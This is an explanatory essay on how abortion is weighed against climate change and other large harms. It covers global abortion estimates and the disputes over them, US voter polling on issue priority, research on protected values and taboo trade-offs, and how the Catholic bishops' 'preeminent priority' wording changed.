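# Weighing abortion against climate change and other large-scale harms

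## What it means to rank abortion against other harms

Robert McElroy, then the Catholic bishop of San Diego, claimed in *Conscience, Candidates and Discipleship in Voting* (2020), a speech at the University of San Diego, that unchecked climate change will kill more people in the long run than abortion. He was addressing Catholic voters in an election year, many of whom put abortion before every other issue. Ranking harms in this way is a form of priority setting, which means deciding which problems get limited money, effort, attention or votes first. Donors, legislators and health ministries also have to set priorities. Abortion is unusually hard to rank because people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether it is a harm, and many supporters of abortion rights hold that the harm lies in denying it.

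Whether McElroy's claim is true depends partly on the period, the territory and the rule for what counts as a death. McElroy cited more than 750,000 abortions a year in the United States but spoke of climate deaths worldwide. The usual worldwide figure for abortions is about 73 million a year, nearly a hundred times the US figure, so the choice of territory alone can decide the result.

The rule for counting deaths matters even more. McElroy counted each abortion as the death of a child. A listener who thinks an early embryo has no claim on anyone would also accept that climate change kills more people, but for a different reason, because on that view almost nobody dies in an abortion. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle how to vote.

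### Three questions inside "which is worse?"

"Which is worse?" can mean how wrong a single act is, how much harm occurs across all cases, or where the next dollar, hour or vote will do the most good. Economists call the effect of that additional dollar, hour or vote its marginal effect, as distinct from the size of the whole problem.

The answers can differ widely. In an invented city, 20 residents die by murder each year, 200 in road crashes and 60 from carbon monoxide leaking from old heaters. The city council has one million dollars to spend.

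| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Share that $1 million would prevent | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Road crashes | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Faulty heaters | 60 | 50% | 30 |

Murder ranks first by the wrongness of the act, followed by careless driving and then failing to service a heater. The order by total harm is crashes, heaters, murder, and the order by how much harm the money can prevent is heaters, crashes, murder. These lists can differ without anyone on the council having made a mistake. A councillor who says "murder is worse than a faulty heater" does not disagree with one who says "fix the heaters first", because the first is comparing how wrong the acts are and the second is deciding how to spend the money.

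Arguments about abortion often mix these questions. When the United States bishops called abortion the "preeminent" issue in 2019, they gave one reason about the act, that it attacks life directly, and one about the total, that it destroys a very large number of lives. *Preeminent is Not the Same as Most Urgent* (2019), a post on the religion website Patheos, replied with an argument about timing. It argued that a country that fails to reduce abortion in the next year or two can still do so in the following decade, but cannot do later what it fails to do about warming in the next few years.

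That is a real argument about where effort should go first, but it has a gap. An opponent of abortion will answer that abortions during the intervening decade are just as irreversible as the carbon, because those lives are lost even if it is still possible to act later.

### The product behind most rankings

Most attempts to compare such harms in numbers use, openly or not, a simple product:

**harm prevented = number of cases × loss per case × share of cases that the action can prevent**

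Multiplying the first two factors gives the total harm. The third is needed to decide what to do about it, and anyone comparing two uses of money must then divide by what each one costs. The calculation does not include the wrongness of the act. Someone who thinks a deliberate killing is worse than an accidental death can enter a larger loss per case, or can object that the calculation omits what matters most.

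A measure that lowered the number of abortions in the United States by 1 percent would mean 11,260 fewer a year, based on the latest national estimate of about 1,126,000. If each abortion counts as much as the death of a child, the measure does as much good as saving 11,260 children. If each counts for a hundredth of that, it does as much good as saving about 113. If an abortion involves no loss to anyone, the figure is zero, and only the effect on the women remains. They may have given birth against their will or may have welcomed help to avoid the pregnancy, so this effect can be good or bad and has to be calculated separately. Many published rankings leave it out.

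Each of the main disputes concerns one of the factors. Disputes about the number of cases include how many abortions take place, how many people warming will kill, and whether to count embryos that die naturally. Disputes about the loss per case concern moral status and how bad an early death is. Moral uncertainty, being unsure which moral view is true, also affects this factor, because an unsure person has to decide how to act given several possible values for the loss. Disputes about the share prevented concern what laws, clinics, contraception or a single vote can change. Some philosophers object more radically that the loss in an abortion and the loss in, say, a famine may not fit on one scale, in which case the factors cannot be multiplied.

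### Moral status and the stages of pregnancy

A being has moral status if its interests or its life count morally for its own sake, not just because someone else cares about it. An ordinary adult has full moral status, and a stone has none. Status comes all at once on some views, at fertilisation, birth or some point between them, and grows by degrees on others. Moral weight is a related but narrower idea. It is a number for how much one outcome counts against another, such as a fetal death against a child's death. The "hundredth" in the example above was a moral weight.

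Many views tie moral status to development, so the timing of an abortion affects the comparison. Doctors count pregnancy from the first day of the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilisation, so a woman who is "six weeks pregnant" carries an embryo roughly four weeks old. The developing human is called an embryo until about ten weeks on this count and a fetus after that. With intensive care, some babies survive outside the womb from around 22 to 24 weeks. A full-term birth comes at about 40 weeks.

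Most abortions take place early in this span. According to *Abortion in the United States*, a fact sheet from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 40 percent of the abortions that American states reported for 2022 took place by six weeks, 53 percent at seven to 13 weeks and 7 percent at 14 weeks or later. About 79 percent took place at nine weeks or earlier, and so ended the life of an embryo rather than a fetus. Someone who thinks that moral status begins at 14 weeks, for example, would include only 7 percent of the total in the product.

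Induced abortion is the deliberate ending of a pregnancy. Miscarriage is the spontaneous loss of an embryo or fetus, and stillbirth is a fetal death late in pregnancy or during labour, which international statistics usually count from 28 weeks. Medical writers often call a miscarriage a "spontaneous abortion". *Pregnancies, abortions, and pregnancy intentions* (Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues, 2019) counts stillbirths as miscarriages and leaves out losses before five weeks.

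Comparisons can be misleading when statistics count different things. *Epidemiological trends in abortion and miscarriage between 1990 and 2019* gives 42.4 million cases of the two together for 2019, far fewer than the usual figure for induced abortion alone. It uses a different measure, so it can't be used to check that figure. The paper also gives 19,565 deaths for the year, which are deaths of women. A reader could conclude from one set of statistics that abortion involves tens of millions of deaths a year and from another that it involves fewer than twenty thousand.

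### Counts of abortions and of deaths

*Full-Year Estimates Show Overall Stability in Abortion Incidence* (Maddow-Zimet and Forouzan, Guttmacher Institute, 2026) gives the newest annual count for the United States. It estimates that clinicians provided 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, compared with 1,124,000 in 2024. The 2025 figure is the highest since 2009 and about 50% more than the 750,000 McElroy mentioned, but well below the 1990 peak of slightly over 1.6 million. It is an undercount because it omits abortions with pills that women obtain from foreign websites or community networks, and the few that take place under exceptions to total state bans.

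The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Abortion* (2025) that around 73 million abortions take place worldwide each year. Deaths from all causes among people already born came to 58 million in 2019, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Ordinary death statistics do not include abortions, so the two figures do not overlap. If each abortion is counted as a death, the total is about 131 million deaths a year, and abortion accounts for 56 percent of them.

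Christian Today's *Abortion was leading cause of death worldwide in 2025* (2026) draws that inference in its headline and compares the 73 million abortions with 10 million deaths from cancer and 17 million from infectious diseases. The conclusion follows only for readers who already count an embryo's death the same as anyone else's, and those readers also need to account for the embryos that die naturally. A smaller problem is that the 73 million is a statistical model's estimate of the annual average for 2015 to 2019, not a count for 2025.

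### How researchers model the 73 million

Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues (2020) estimate that there are 73.3 million abortions a year, with an 80 percent uncertainty interval of 66.7 to 82.0 million. Their paper, *Unintended pregnancy and abortion by income, region, and the legal status of abortion*, was a joint effort of the Guttmacher Institute, WHO and the University of Massachusetts.

They begin with women aged 15 to 49 in each country and sort them by whether they are married and by their need for contraception. Some want to avoid pregnancy and use no method. Others use a method, which may fail. The rest have no need of one. For each group the model multiplies three quantities:

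**abortions = number of women × risk of pregnancy × probability that a pregnancy ends in abortion**

The country's total is the sum of the abortions in each group. If a million women in one group each have a 20 percent chance of pregnancy in a year, and half of their pregnancies end in abortion, that group contributes 100,000.

The United Nations supplies the numbers of women and live births. The risk and the probability are mostly unknown, so the model infers them from whatever evidence a country has. The number of births constrains these estimates, since pregnancies must add up to births, abortions and miscarriages. (The researchers assume one miscarriage for every five births and one for every ten abortions.) Surveys that ask mothers whether they had wanted the pregnancy also help. Where a country has little evidence, the model draws on data from countries that the researchers expect to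 be similar and widens the uncertainty interval.

The direct evidence on abortion consists of 1,899 observations from 105 countries. The model treats more than half of these, 1,019, only as minimums, meaning that the true rate is probably no lower. It does this with all official counts from countries where abortion is not broadly legal. For many such countries, researchers have instead estimated the rate indirectly. They count the women treated in hospital for complications of abortion, ask health professionals what share of all women having abortions end up in hospital, and scale up. If the professionals say one in five, the researchers multiply by five. The estimate depends heavily on that multiplier. Bearak and colleagues note in their 2019 protocol that the published studies gave no margin of error for it, so their model adds one.

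According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Unintended Pregnancy and Abortion Worldwide*, 75 countries, home to three-quarters of the world's women of reproductive age, had reliable abortion data for at least one year. The modellers tested their model by removing each country's data in turn, and found it well calibrated. They could not run that check for North Africa and the Middle East, which had no reliable abortion data, but the world total still includes the region.

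A previous study estimated that there were 59.3 million abortions a year in 2010–14. Bearak and colleagues estimated 71.4 million for the same years, a fifth more, with an interval from 64.6 to 79.7 million. The old estimate lies outside this interval, so a change of method and data moved the total further than the stated uncertainty would suggest. The interval around 73.3 million is therefore probably too narrow.

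### Why critics give a lower figure

Opponents of abortion give such doubts more weight. Calum Miller, who has argued that preventing abortions deserves a high priority, thinks that methods for estimating illegal abortions are generally unreliable and inflate the numbers. Miller thinks it reasonable to assume there are at least 30 million abortions a year, more than 9 million of them in China. Miller considers this figure a safe minimum, not an estimate of the true total.

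The critics' best evidence comes from places that legalised abortion and began to record it. Mestrovic (2023), in *Estimation issues for the incidence of illegal or underreported abortion*, written for the group Secular Pro-Life, points to Argentina. The model estimated 368,000 abortions a year there for 2015–19. Argentina legalised abortion at the end of 2020 and recorded 73,487 in 2021 and 96,664 in 2022, about a fifth and just over a quarter of the estimate. Mestrovic also doubts the estimate of 170,000 a year for Chile, which would mean 80 abortions for every 100 births in 2019. Mestrovic criticises the low estimates too, including those of the Chilean doctor Elard Koch. One of Koch's methods extrapolates from Spanish figures for 1987, when many private clinics were not reporting fully.

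Koch had raised a similar objection years earlier, comparing an estimate of 122,455 abortions in Mexico City in 2009 with official records and calling it at least ten times too high. The Guttmacher Institute's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2012) replied that those records covered only legal abortions in public facilities, and so missed private clinics and women who took pills at home. It added that the shift from clandestine to recorded abortions can take several years. Argentina's rise of almost a third in recorded abortions between the first year and the second fits that account. But most of the gap remained in 2022. Unless the true number had fallen since 2019, the estimate could be right only if some 270,000 abortions went unrecorded that year. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from missing records and how much from a bad estimate.

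If the quarter of women who live in countries without reliable data had abortions at the world average rate, they would account for some 18 million of the 73 million. Excluding all of those abortions leaves about 55 million. To get down to 30 million, a critic must also reject much of the evidence from countries whose data the modellers consider reliable, some of which comes from surveys and indirect studies rather than complete registers. Rejecting that much evidence is defensible for setting a floor but too strict for a best guess. Among the modellers themselves, Popinchalk, Beavin and Bearak of the Guttmacher Institute (2021) call the evidence on abortion numbers "scarce and of variable quality" in *The state of global abortion data*. *Epidemiology of second trimester induced abortion in Ethiopia* describes the methods behind the global estimates as controversial.

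Whether the count is 30 or 73 million affects the ranking less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. At 30 million, abortions no longer exceed deaths from all causes, but they still exceed the 17 million deaths that Christian Today attributes to all infectious diseases. Using the higher count multiplies the total loss by about two and a half, while changing the loss assigned to each abortion can move the total from the largest figure in the table to zero.

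## How the public ranks abortion against climate change and other concerns

Very few American voters pick abortion or climate change as the biggest issue facing the country. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey for the US news outlet, 29 percent of voters chose the cost of living from a list of 16 options, 2 percent chose the environment and climate change, and 1 percent chose abortion. Adding each voter's second choice raises these figures to 45, 6 and 2 percent. Echelon Insights, a polling firm, had asked the same question seven months earlier, and its *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) shows the same shares for climate change and abortion, both on first choices and on the two choices combined.

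A gap of one percentage point, such as 20 people against 10 in a sample of 1,000, could easily be chance. A gap of 6 percent to 2 percent is harder to attribute to chance, so climate change probably ranks above abortion on this question, with both far below the cost of living.

Other pollsters have asked similar questions, but not all of their surveys allow abortion to be compared with climate change. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on 10–12 October to name the most important problem in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. These include the environment but not abortion, so any mentions of abortion probably went under "social values", "civil rights" or "other", which together make up 8 percent. In February, Rasmussen Reports offered likely voters eight issues, including climate change but not abortion; the wording is in *Questions* (2026) and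 the results are in *Midterms 2026* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts on 5–14 May what Congress should make a top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). The percentages add up to well over 100, so people could evidently choose more than one issue.

| Survey (2026) | What voters had to name | Top answer | Immigration | Climate or environment | Abortion |
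|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | Biggest issue facing the country | Cost of living, 29% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Most important problem, in their own words | Inflation, 22% | 8% | 1% | No category |
| Rasmussen Reports, February | Most important issue for their vote | Economy, 48% | 17% | 2% | Not offered |
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | Threats to democracy, 37% | 16% | 9% | 3% |

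In the Navigator series, climate change rose from 3 percent in February 2025 to 9 percent in May 2026, while abortion went from 2 to 3 percent.

### How the wording changes the rank

Immigration clearly shows the effect of question wording. In July, 10 percent of voters chose it as their biggest issue. But when the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,917 registered voters from 28 September to 4 October, 59 percent considered it very important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Both results can be true because the first question allowed only one answer, while the second let voters call any number of issues very important. Majorities in the Pew survey also gave that rating to the economy (84 percent), the future of democracy (73), healthcare (68), education (62) and foreign policy (57).

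The polling company Gallup also has voters rate issues separately, but with a higher top grade, "extremely important". Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war rated highest, and that Democrats gave most issues more importance than Republicans did. A higher rating from Democrats than from Republicans on one issue therefore does not show that Democrats put that issue ahead of others.

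Still more voters count as concerned about abortion when the question is worded more loosely. In Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults who could pick several issues, 72 percent included inflation, and abortion and climate change both drew what the firm called "substantial shares". After the November midterm elections, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Abortion rights group says exit polling shows issue shaped midterm votes* (2026) reported that abortion had "played a role" in the decisions of 53 percent of voters in battleground areas. Reproductive Freedom for All, which campaigns for abortion rights and has an interest in a high number, released the poll. A voter who ranked abortion fifth could truthfully say that it played a role. *Abortion Recedes as a Motivator for Democratic Voters* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that abortion had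 mattered less to people's decision to vote than in past elections.

In Gallup's May 2025 survey of moral attitudes, about four in ten Americans called abortion morally wrong, many times the share who call it the country's biggest issue. People can think abortion is wrong without wanting politics to deal with it first, or at all. They can also see nothing wrong with it and still vote mainly on the issue because they want it to stay legal. PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Abortion Legality in 2026* (2026), from an institute that studies religion and politics, found that 58 percent of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, including 82 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 37 percent of Republicans. In the November election, abortion was a weaker motive for turning out, yet KFF notes that abortion rights won most of the state ballot measures on the subject. Majority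 support for legal abortion helps explain this, since people voting on those measures only had to choose a position on abortion, whatever priority they gave it.

Moral judgments of abortion differ far more between countries than within the United States. In a 2013 Pew survey of 40 countries, 93 percent of respondents in the Philippines called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 14 percent in France. It is much harder to find out how people outside the United States rank abortion against other concerns. In *What Worries the World*, a monthly survey by the research company Ipsos, people in about 30 countries choose up to three worries from a list that has included climate change and "moral decline" but not abortion. French respondents who worry about access to abortion cannot choose it, so a low rank for abortion in such a country may reflect the list as much as public opinion.

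### Why both sides can put abortion first

Asking people how important abortion is to them does not reveal which side they are on. People on both sides may rank it first, opponents because they count every abortion as a death, and supporters of abortion rights because a ban makes women continue pregnancies against their will. If 30 percent of voters in some state called abortion their top issue, they could all want it banned, all want it legal, or be evenly split.

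The importance that one side gives abortion can change quickly, as it did in 2022. The US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion that June. According to Pew figures quoted in AllSides' *Abortion Rises in Importance as a Voting Issue, Driven by Democrats* (2022), the share of registered voters who called abortion very important to their vote rose from 43 percent in March to 56 percent in August. Among Democrats and voters who leaned Democratic, it rose from 46 to 71 percent, while among Republicans it barely moved, from 40 to 41 percent. Supporters of abortion rights had lost a legal protection, and people tend to give priority to what they are losing. Neither the number of abortions nor public knowledge of embryos had changed enough to explain the shift.

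In October 2022, Gallup found that 42 percent of voters called abortion extremely important, compared with 27 percent in 2006 and 17 percent in 2002. The poll is also one of the few that compare abortion with climate change within a single party. Among Democrats, 51 percent rated abortion extremely important and 49 percent rated climate change that way, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters' concerns before midterms* (2022). The poll covered 1,009 adults with a margin of error of four points, and the margin for Democrats alone must be wider, so the two issues were effectively tied. Republicans put the economy first, at 64 percent.

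The Democratic surge did not last. Briefly's *Abortion may no longer be a top priority for Democratic voters* (2025), a digest of news reports, cites PRRI data showing that the share of Democrats who called abortion important to their vote fell from 55 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025, while the Republican share stayed about the same. It also mentions a September 2025 poll by the news site The 19th and SurveyMonkey, in which the voters who cared most about abortion were those who wanted it banned. PRRI's *Trump’s Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025), based on a survey from 15 August to 8 September 2025, found that neither party had a majority who called abortion a critical issue. More Republicans called immigration (56 percent) and crime (53 percent) critical, and more Democrats called the health of democracy (72 percent), basic rights (65 percent) and healthcare (64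 percent) critical. Majorities in both parties said the same of the cost of housing and everyday expenses.

Religious groups differ sharply on whether abortion should be legal. According to PRRI figures reported by Religion News Service, 72 percent of white evangelical Protestants, 69 percent of Latter-day Saints and 58 percent of Hispanic Protestants think it should be illegal in all or most cases. But opposing legal abortion doesn't necessarily make it a group's main concern. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), 51 percent of white evangelicals and 52 percent of Republicans rated immigration a critical issue.

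Votes are an even less direct guide to how people rank these concerns. In the national voter poll in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), white evangelicals voted for Republicans 82 to 16 percent in November. Catholics, whose bishops tell them that abortion is the preeminent issue, split 50 to 48. Some Catholics may have disagreed with the bishops about abortion, some may have agreed but put other issues first, and some may have doubted that their vote would change anything.

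### Values that people refuse to trade

Pollsters who make voters choose one issue assume that voters can weigh it against the others, but some people refuse to weigh them at all. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call values "protected" if people say they would not trade them for anything else, especially money (*Protected Values*, 1997).

Baron and Spranca gave participants a list of acts they might oppose, including abortion and the destruction of natural forests, and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. People who refused any trade-off for an act also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference to how wrong it was. They felt a duty to prevent the act, became angry at the thought of a trade-off, and were inclined to deny that anyone would ever need to make one. Baron and Spranca attributed this pattern to rules about what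 a person may do. Someone who holds the rule "do not take part in an abortion" cares about their own part in it as well as how many abortions take place, so they might vote against a law that pays for some abortions even if it would lower the total.

The same pattern appeared across the five experiments in the paper, but later work suggests that the refusals are less firm than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) had participants think of counterexamples, and many then gave up the absolute claim. Participants were also more willing to accept a trade when the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit large. Ilana Ritov and Baron (1999) reported that people with protected values are especially reluctant to cause a harm to prevent a larger one, but Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin (2004) found no such bias in their experiments.

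A voter who says "no number of other deaths could outweigh abortion" may be stating a considered principle or may never have thought about a hard case, and a single survey answer cannot show which. The same is true of someone who says that no economic gain could justify the loss of a species. Many people refuse to compare some values, but their refusal does not settle the philosophical question of whether those values can be compared.

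### Anger at the comparison itself

Refusing to make a trade-off also affects how people judge others who consider it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) told participants about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a young boy's liver transplant. In one version, the alternative was to save the hospital a million dollars. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets something people hold sacred against something ordinary. In the other, the alternative was to save another sick boy, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred things. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and how long the administrator thought about it.

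Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money over Johnny. They also thought worse of an administrator who saved Johnny after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two boys, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide, and took this as a sign of seriousness.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found a related reaction outside the laboratory in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land. Among those who held it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced opposition. The study tested the same idea as the hospital experiment in a different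 setting, but did not repeat that experiment exactly.

The distinction helps explain why the same comparison can seem reasonable to one listener and offensive to another, though neither reaction is evidence of how large the harms are. McElroy compared deaths from climate change with deaths from abortion, which an opponent of abortion can hear as a tragic trade-off. The same listener may hear a comparison between abortion and petrol prices as putting a price on children. A supporter of abortion rights may react similarly to a proposal to give up legal abortion in return for a carbon tax, because it treats women's control of their bodies as something to bargain with.

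### When larger numbers make no difference

Even people willing to compare harms often take little account of their size. William Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and the third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

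Critics fairly objected that the survey also described the birds as a share of the whole population, ranging from "much less than 1 percent" to "about 2 percent", so a respondent who paid attention to those shares would have seen three small problems of similar size. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson listed more than 30 studies in which people offered more for a larger benefit. Insensitivity to numbers is therefore common but not universal, and clear questions reduce it. Even when offers rise, they often rise much less than the quantity does.

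The bird study cannot establish whether opinions about abortion work in the same way. If they do, settling whether there are 30 or 73 million abortions a year, or doubling an estimate of climate deaths, would change few people's priorities. This kind of inattention is different from a protected value. A donor who would give the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 has probably just not thought about the difference, and might be glad to have it pointed out. Someone who holds that one abortion is already intolerable can know the figures and still deny that they affect how wrong the act is.

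Polls are good evidence of what people care about, which an elected government has reason to consider, but they are poor evidence of which harm is greater. The share of Democrats who called abortion very important rose by 25 points in five months, too short a time for any estimate of the harm to change that much. The samples also consist of registered voters in the United States, so they leave out most of those whose lives are in dispute, including embryos, people in poorer countries exposed to extreme heat, and anyone who will be born in 2080.

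## The case for putting abortion first

Polls that count how many people put abortion first rarely record their reasons. The Catholic bishops of the United States have set out theirs in a series of documents for voters, arguing mainly from the kind of act that abortion is. Calum Miller has made a secular case to donors, based mainly on how many abortions a donor could prevent.

In 2019 the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) reissued its guide for voters, *Forming Consciences for Faithful Citizenship* (2015), with a letter calling abortion "our preeminent priority". The bishops' reasons were that it attacks life directly, takes place within the family, and destroys many lives. They added that Catholics could not ignore racism, the environmental crisis, poverty or the death penalty.

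In this vocabulary, a direct attack aims at someone's death, as a goal or as a means to one. On the bishops' view, a doctor who performs an abortion intends a death. A driver who burns petrol does not intend anyone to die in a heatwave, even if emissions like the driver's make such deaths more likely. In *Priorities at the Polls*, Archbishop Joseph Naumann calls the family the place where a person should be most loved and protected, which makes an attack there more serious. Naumann also says there were nearly 64 million abortions in the United States in the almost 50 years when the Supreme Court protected the right to abortion, or about 1.3 million a year.

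The bishops need more than one of these reasons to put abortion first. They regard euthanasia as a direct attack too, and one that often happens within families, but it ends far fewer lives in the United States. The number of deaths therefore puts abortion ahead of other direct killings, while its directness is supposed to put it ahead of unintended harms, however many people they kill. Showing that climate change will kill more people than abortion would answer the argument from numbers but not the argument from directness.

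The bishops have also compared these issues to parts of a house. A passage from their 1998 statement, reprinted by the parish of St. Anastasia (2020), describes abortion and euthanasia as striking at the foundation, while other issues are the walls and crossbeams. Bishop Michael Burbidge, then chair of the bishops' pro-life committee, repeated the comparison in Our Sunday Visitor's *U.S. bishop explains why abortion is a genuine 'priority' amid elections* (2023). People do have to be alive to benefit from housing or schools. But famine also kills children, so to rank abortion above it the bishops still have to rely on the claim that a direct attack is worse.

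### Intrinsic evils and prudential judgments

In Catholic moral theology, an intrinsic evil is an act that is wrong whatever its circumstances or purpose. Most political questions call for prudential judgment, or deciding how best to pursue a good end in the circumstances. The bishops say Catholics have a duty to care for the environment, but two Catholics who accept that duty can disagree about a carbon tax or how fast to close coal plants.

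In *Living the Gospel of Life* (1998), the bishops acknowledged that good people often disagree about which problems to address and which policies to adopt. But they insisted that everyone must begin with a commitment never to intentionally kill an innocent person. They applied the same rule to direct attacks on civilians in war. In a 2011 note to their voting guide, they explained that the guide does not list issues "for equal consideration", because some involve intrinsic evils and others do not.

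This distinction concerns what can justify an act, not how bad the act is. Catholic teaching also holds that lying is always wrong, yet a lie about a birthday present is less serious than a reckless war. To get from "never permissible" to "first priority", the bishops also have to appeal to how grave abortion is and how often it happens.

Legislators who oppose abortion also face prudential questions, such as whether a ban, a limit on public funding or more help for mothers would prevent the most abortions. They can reasonably disagree about the answer. The bishops accept that kind of disagreement, but they do not accept that an official may support abortion itself.

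### When a Catholic may vote for a supporter of legal abortion

Voters are less directly involved in abortion than legislators are. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, then head of the Vatican's doctrinal office and later Pope Benedict XVI, discussed their responsibility in a 2004 memorandum to the American bishops, which Michael Fox (2026) summarises in *New Catholic Bishops Voting Guides...*. A Catholic who votes for a candidate because of the candidate's support for legal abortion shares in the wrong. Ratzinger called this formal cooperation. A Catholic who rejects that position but votes for the candidate for other reasons cooperates only remotely. The Church permits such a vote for proportionate reasons, meaning reasons grave enough to justify this indirect help.

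Ratzinger gave no formula for deciding what is proportionate, and the answer depends on what the voter thinks is at stake. If a voter weighs a candidate's climate policy against all 1,126,000 abortions a year in the United States, almost nothing will seem grave enough. But one election rarely decides whether they all take place. Suppose electing the rival candidate would create a one in ten chance of a law that prevents 20,000 abortions a year. The expected difference is then 2,000 abortions a year, and many more reasons could be proportionate to that.

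Charles Chaput, later archbishop of Philadelphia, proposed a more personal test in 2008. He would not vote for a candidate who supported legal abortion, but granted that serious Catholics might, if they had a reason they could "explain, with a clean heart, to the victims of abortion". A small tax cut fails this test. The test is less useful when either choice puts lives at risk, because the voter has to imagine facing only one group of victims. A voter who expects the anti-abortion candidate to start a war could just as well ask how to justify voting for that candidate to the people who would die in it. Chaput could answer that abortion, unlike most other causes of death, is a direct attack, but then his argument depends on that distinction, and the imagined conversation adds little.

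### How the bishops' wording changed

The word "preeminent" has a longer history than the 2019 letter, and its meaning has shifted.

| Year | Document | What the bishops called abortion | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *Living the Gospel of Life* | With euthanasia, one of the "preeminent threats to human dignity" | Bishops' conference |
| 2007 | *Forming Consciences for Faithful Citizenship* | With euthanasia, a preeminent threat | Full body of bishops, 221 to 4 |
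| 2019 | New introductory letter | "Our preeminent priority" | Full body of bishops |
| 2023 | New introductory note | "Our pre-eminent priority" | Full body of bishops, 225 to 11, with 7 abstentions |
| 2026 | Two guides for clergy | No use of "preeminent" for abortion | Committee text, no vote by the full body |

The 2019 letter called abortion alone the preeminent priority. This goes further than calling it a preeminent threat, because it is a judgment about where effort should go first as well as how serious abortion is.

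The bishops argued over the change before they approved it. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2019), Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago wanted to add a full paragraph by Pope Francis that criticised people for acting as if only one ethical cause counted. The drafters had accepted its statement that the lives of the poor are "equally sacred", but left out the criticism. McElroy supported Cupich and said that abortion's preeminence was not Catholic teaching. Chaput replied that other issues were equal in dignity and that the priority reflected the circumstances of the Church in the United States. The bishops applauded Chaput and rejected the full paragraph by 143 votes to 69.

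Chaput's reply makes the claim narrower than it sounds. If the priority depends on American circumstances, it need not hold in a country with few abortions and frequent famines, and it could lapse in the United States if circumstances changed. Cardinal Daniel DiNardo, the outgoing president of the bishops' conference, made a related judgment at a news conference during the same meeting, calling global warming important but not urgent. Catholic teaching on abortion gives no evidence for that judgment, which is about the climate.

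A 2023 draft of a new introduction called abortion "a" preeminent priority. Fox reports that Burbidge won an amendment changing this back to "our", which mattered because "a" preeminent priority could be one of several. The final text kept the argument from the number of lives lost, now more than a million a year in the United States, but dropped the argument about the family. It also described the unborn as the most vulnerable and voiceless. According to America (2023), some bishops had wanted to rewrite the whole guide, partly to cover climate change and the teaching of Pope Francis. The conference put off the rewrite until after the 2024 election and has committed to doing it in 2027.

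### The clergy guides of September 2026

Before the 2026 midterm elections, the conference published two guides for priests and deacons, *Outlines for Clergy Formation on Faithful Citizenship* (2026) and *Preaching on Faithful Citizenship* (2026). Some bishops had asked for such guidance, Tyler Arnold reports in *U.S. bishops offer pre-midterms guidance on faithful citizenship*. Neither guide calls abortion preeminent. In the *Outlines* the word describes the doctrine that God became human, and in the preaching guide it describes Jesus as an example to follow.

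The *Outlines* put abortion first in a list of issues that also includes racial equality, immigration, and war and peace. The position may mean little, because the list is alphabetical apart from racial equality and economic inequities. The advice on comparing issues is more informative. The *Outlines* tell clergy to avoid "moral equivalency", defined as giving every issue the same moral weight, and also to avoid concentrating on one issue and excluding others. A priest who follows this advice may still believe that abortion is the gravest issue, but can't preach as if it were the only one.

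The preaching guide lists 13 topics for priests to cover over the year, with "Human Life" first and care for the environment eleventh. The list isn't alphabetical, so the order could be deliberate, though the writers do not call it a ranking. They treat abortion mainly on 4 October, Respect Life Sunday, when they recommend practical help for pregnant women and forgiveness for those who have had abortions. They give no voting advice for that day. Migration is a theme on three of the eight Sundays the guide covers. In a checklist at the end, priests consider whether they have preached too much on one issue at the expense of others.

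Fox treats the missing word as a break with the conference's practice since 2007. The omission changes what priests receive, but it does not cancel the earlier wording. The Committee on Domestic Justice and Human Development prepared the guides for priests, and the conference's general secretary authorised them. The full body of bishops approved the higher-ranking texts, which are the main voting guide (2015) and the introduction (2023). The *Outlines* refer clergy to the main voting guide for further reading. Catholics who say that their bishops still call abortion the preeminent priority are therefore right.

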